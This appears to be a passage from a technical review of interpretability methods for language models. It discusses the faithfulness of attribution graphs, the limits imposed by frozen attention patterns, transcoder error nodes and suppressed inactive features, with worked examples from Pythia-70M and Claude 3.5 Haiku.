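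A circuit small enough to understand may explain little of a model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses sparse feature circuits that Marks and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model. About 100 features explain most of the behaviour, but it takes about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, the circuits that the researchers interpreted are smaller and have a faithfulness of 0.21. Mueller and colleagues took their formula for f from the same work, so a score of 0.21 means that the interpreted circuits recover about a fifth of the behaviour.

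Ameisen and colleagues do not measure how much their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one for "this is a math problem". Using a logit difference as the output would give a more principled reason for omitting some of these features. A mathematics feature presumably raises the logits of many numbers by similar amounts, so most of its direct effect would cancel in the difference between the logits for 95 and 85. The analyst could then measure how much of that difference the diagram explains without penalizing it for omitting the mathematics feature.

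None of these studies varies only the output nodes of an attribution graph. Zhang and Nanda come closest. They change the metric while keeping the model and the interventions the same, but they study attention heads and MLPs instead of transcoder features. Miller and colleagues mainly vary the ablation, and the 2026 evaluations test the transcoder or the graph for a given target. These studies therefore don't measure how much the choice of output nodes affects faithfulness in real transcoder graphs.

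### Frozen attention

Even a well-chosen target can't add parts of the computation that the method leaves out, such as how attention patterns are formed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered the choices (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer, "B", leads back to a feature active on tokens following "(B)". It doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model used that information to direct its attention, and the graph takes the attention pattern as given.

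Suppose, as a simplification, that one attention head gives the letter B a weight of 0.8 and the other two letters 0.1 each, then copies what it reads. A target of B minus A would remove anything that raises all the letters equally. The remaining effect would still trace back to the letter B through a fixed weight of 0.8, and no edge from "1945" would explain why that weight is not 0.1.

An intervention that also freezes attention has the same limitation. Suppressing the features for 1945 would leave the weight at 0.8 and the head would keep copying B, so the result would match the graph. Without the freeze, attention might move to another letter. To test an answer that may depend on attention, the experimenter has to let the model recompute its attention patterns after the intervention. In follow-up experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on the correct choice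 and crucial to the answer, but they are unsure of the full mechanism.

They also proposed, in 2025, a way to attribute attention itself. Before softmax, a head's attention score from position i to position j has the form

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ M x_j

where x_i and x_j are the vectors at the two positions and M is a matrix that belongs to the head. Writing each vector as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. In the quiz example, a pair might consist of a feature for the question at position i and a "correct answer" feature at position j. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every two positions, and the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads. The OpenMOSS graphs that Neuronpedia describes, which include nodes for attention, are another response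 to this gap.

### Error nodes

Another gap is whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest 18L transcoder and 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder. The error can be much larger on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the refusal features could not be traced to their origin. Tracing back from a target that compared refusing with complying would probably lead to the same refusal features and stop at the same error nodes.

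Error terms can also make a graph look better than it is. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a fact in a language model with MEMIT, a technique that edits a model's weights, and kept using the transcoder from before the edit. On prompts about the changed fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the more lenient completeness score fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about neighbouring facts, neither score changed much. The paper interprets this as the error nodes absorbing what the old transcoder could no longer model. The local replacement model would still have matched the edited model's outputs exactly, because the error terms guarantee it.

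The guarantee does not cover interventions. The local replacement model holds the error terms constant, but in the real model, the part of the computation they represent may change when a feature changes. A graph with large error nodes is therefore least reliable for predicting the effect of an ablation.

### Features that stay inactive

The "can't answer" features that Haiku suppresses when it recognises a name are a harder case, because a faithful account of the answer has to include features that stayed inactive. Suppose one of these features has a threshold of zero and receives +3 from the general context and −4 from the features for Michael Jordan. Its preactivation is −1, so it is inactive and has no node in the graph.

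An analyst who suspects the inactive feature's role can add it to the graph by hand and see the incoming edge of −4. But because the feature's activation is zero, its outgoing edges are zero, and so is its influence on every possible output node, including a logit difference between "basketball" and a word that begins a refusal. Adding the feature by hand also requires knowing which of the millions of inactive features to look for.

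Switching off the Michael Jordan features would raise the "can't answer" feature's preactivation to 3 and activate it. An experimenter who recorded only the basketball logit might see it fall and attribute the whole change to lost support for basketball. Recording the logits of words that begin a refusal as well would show that the Michael Jordan features had also been suppressing a refusal.
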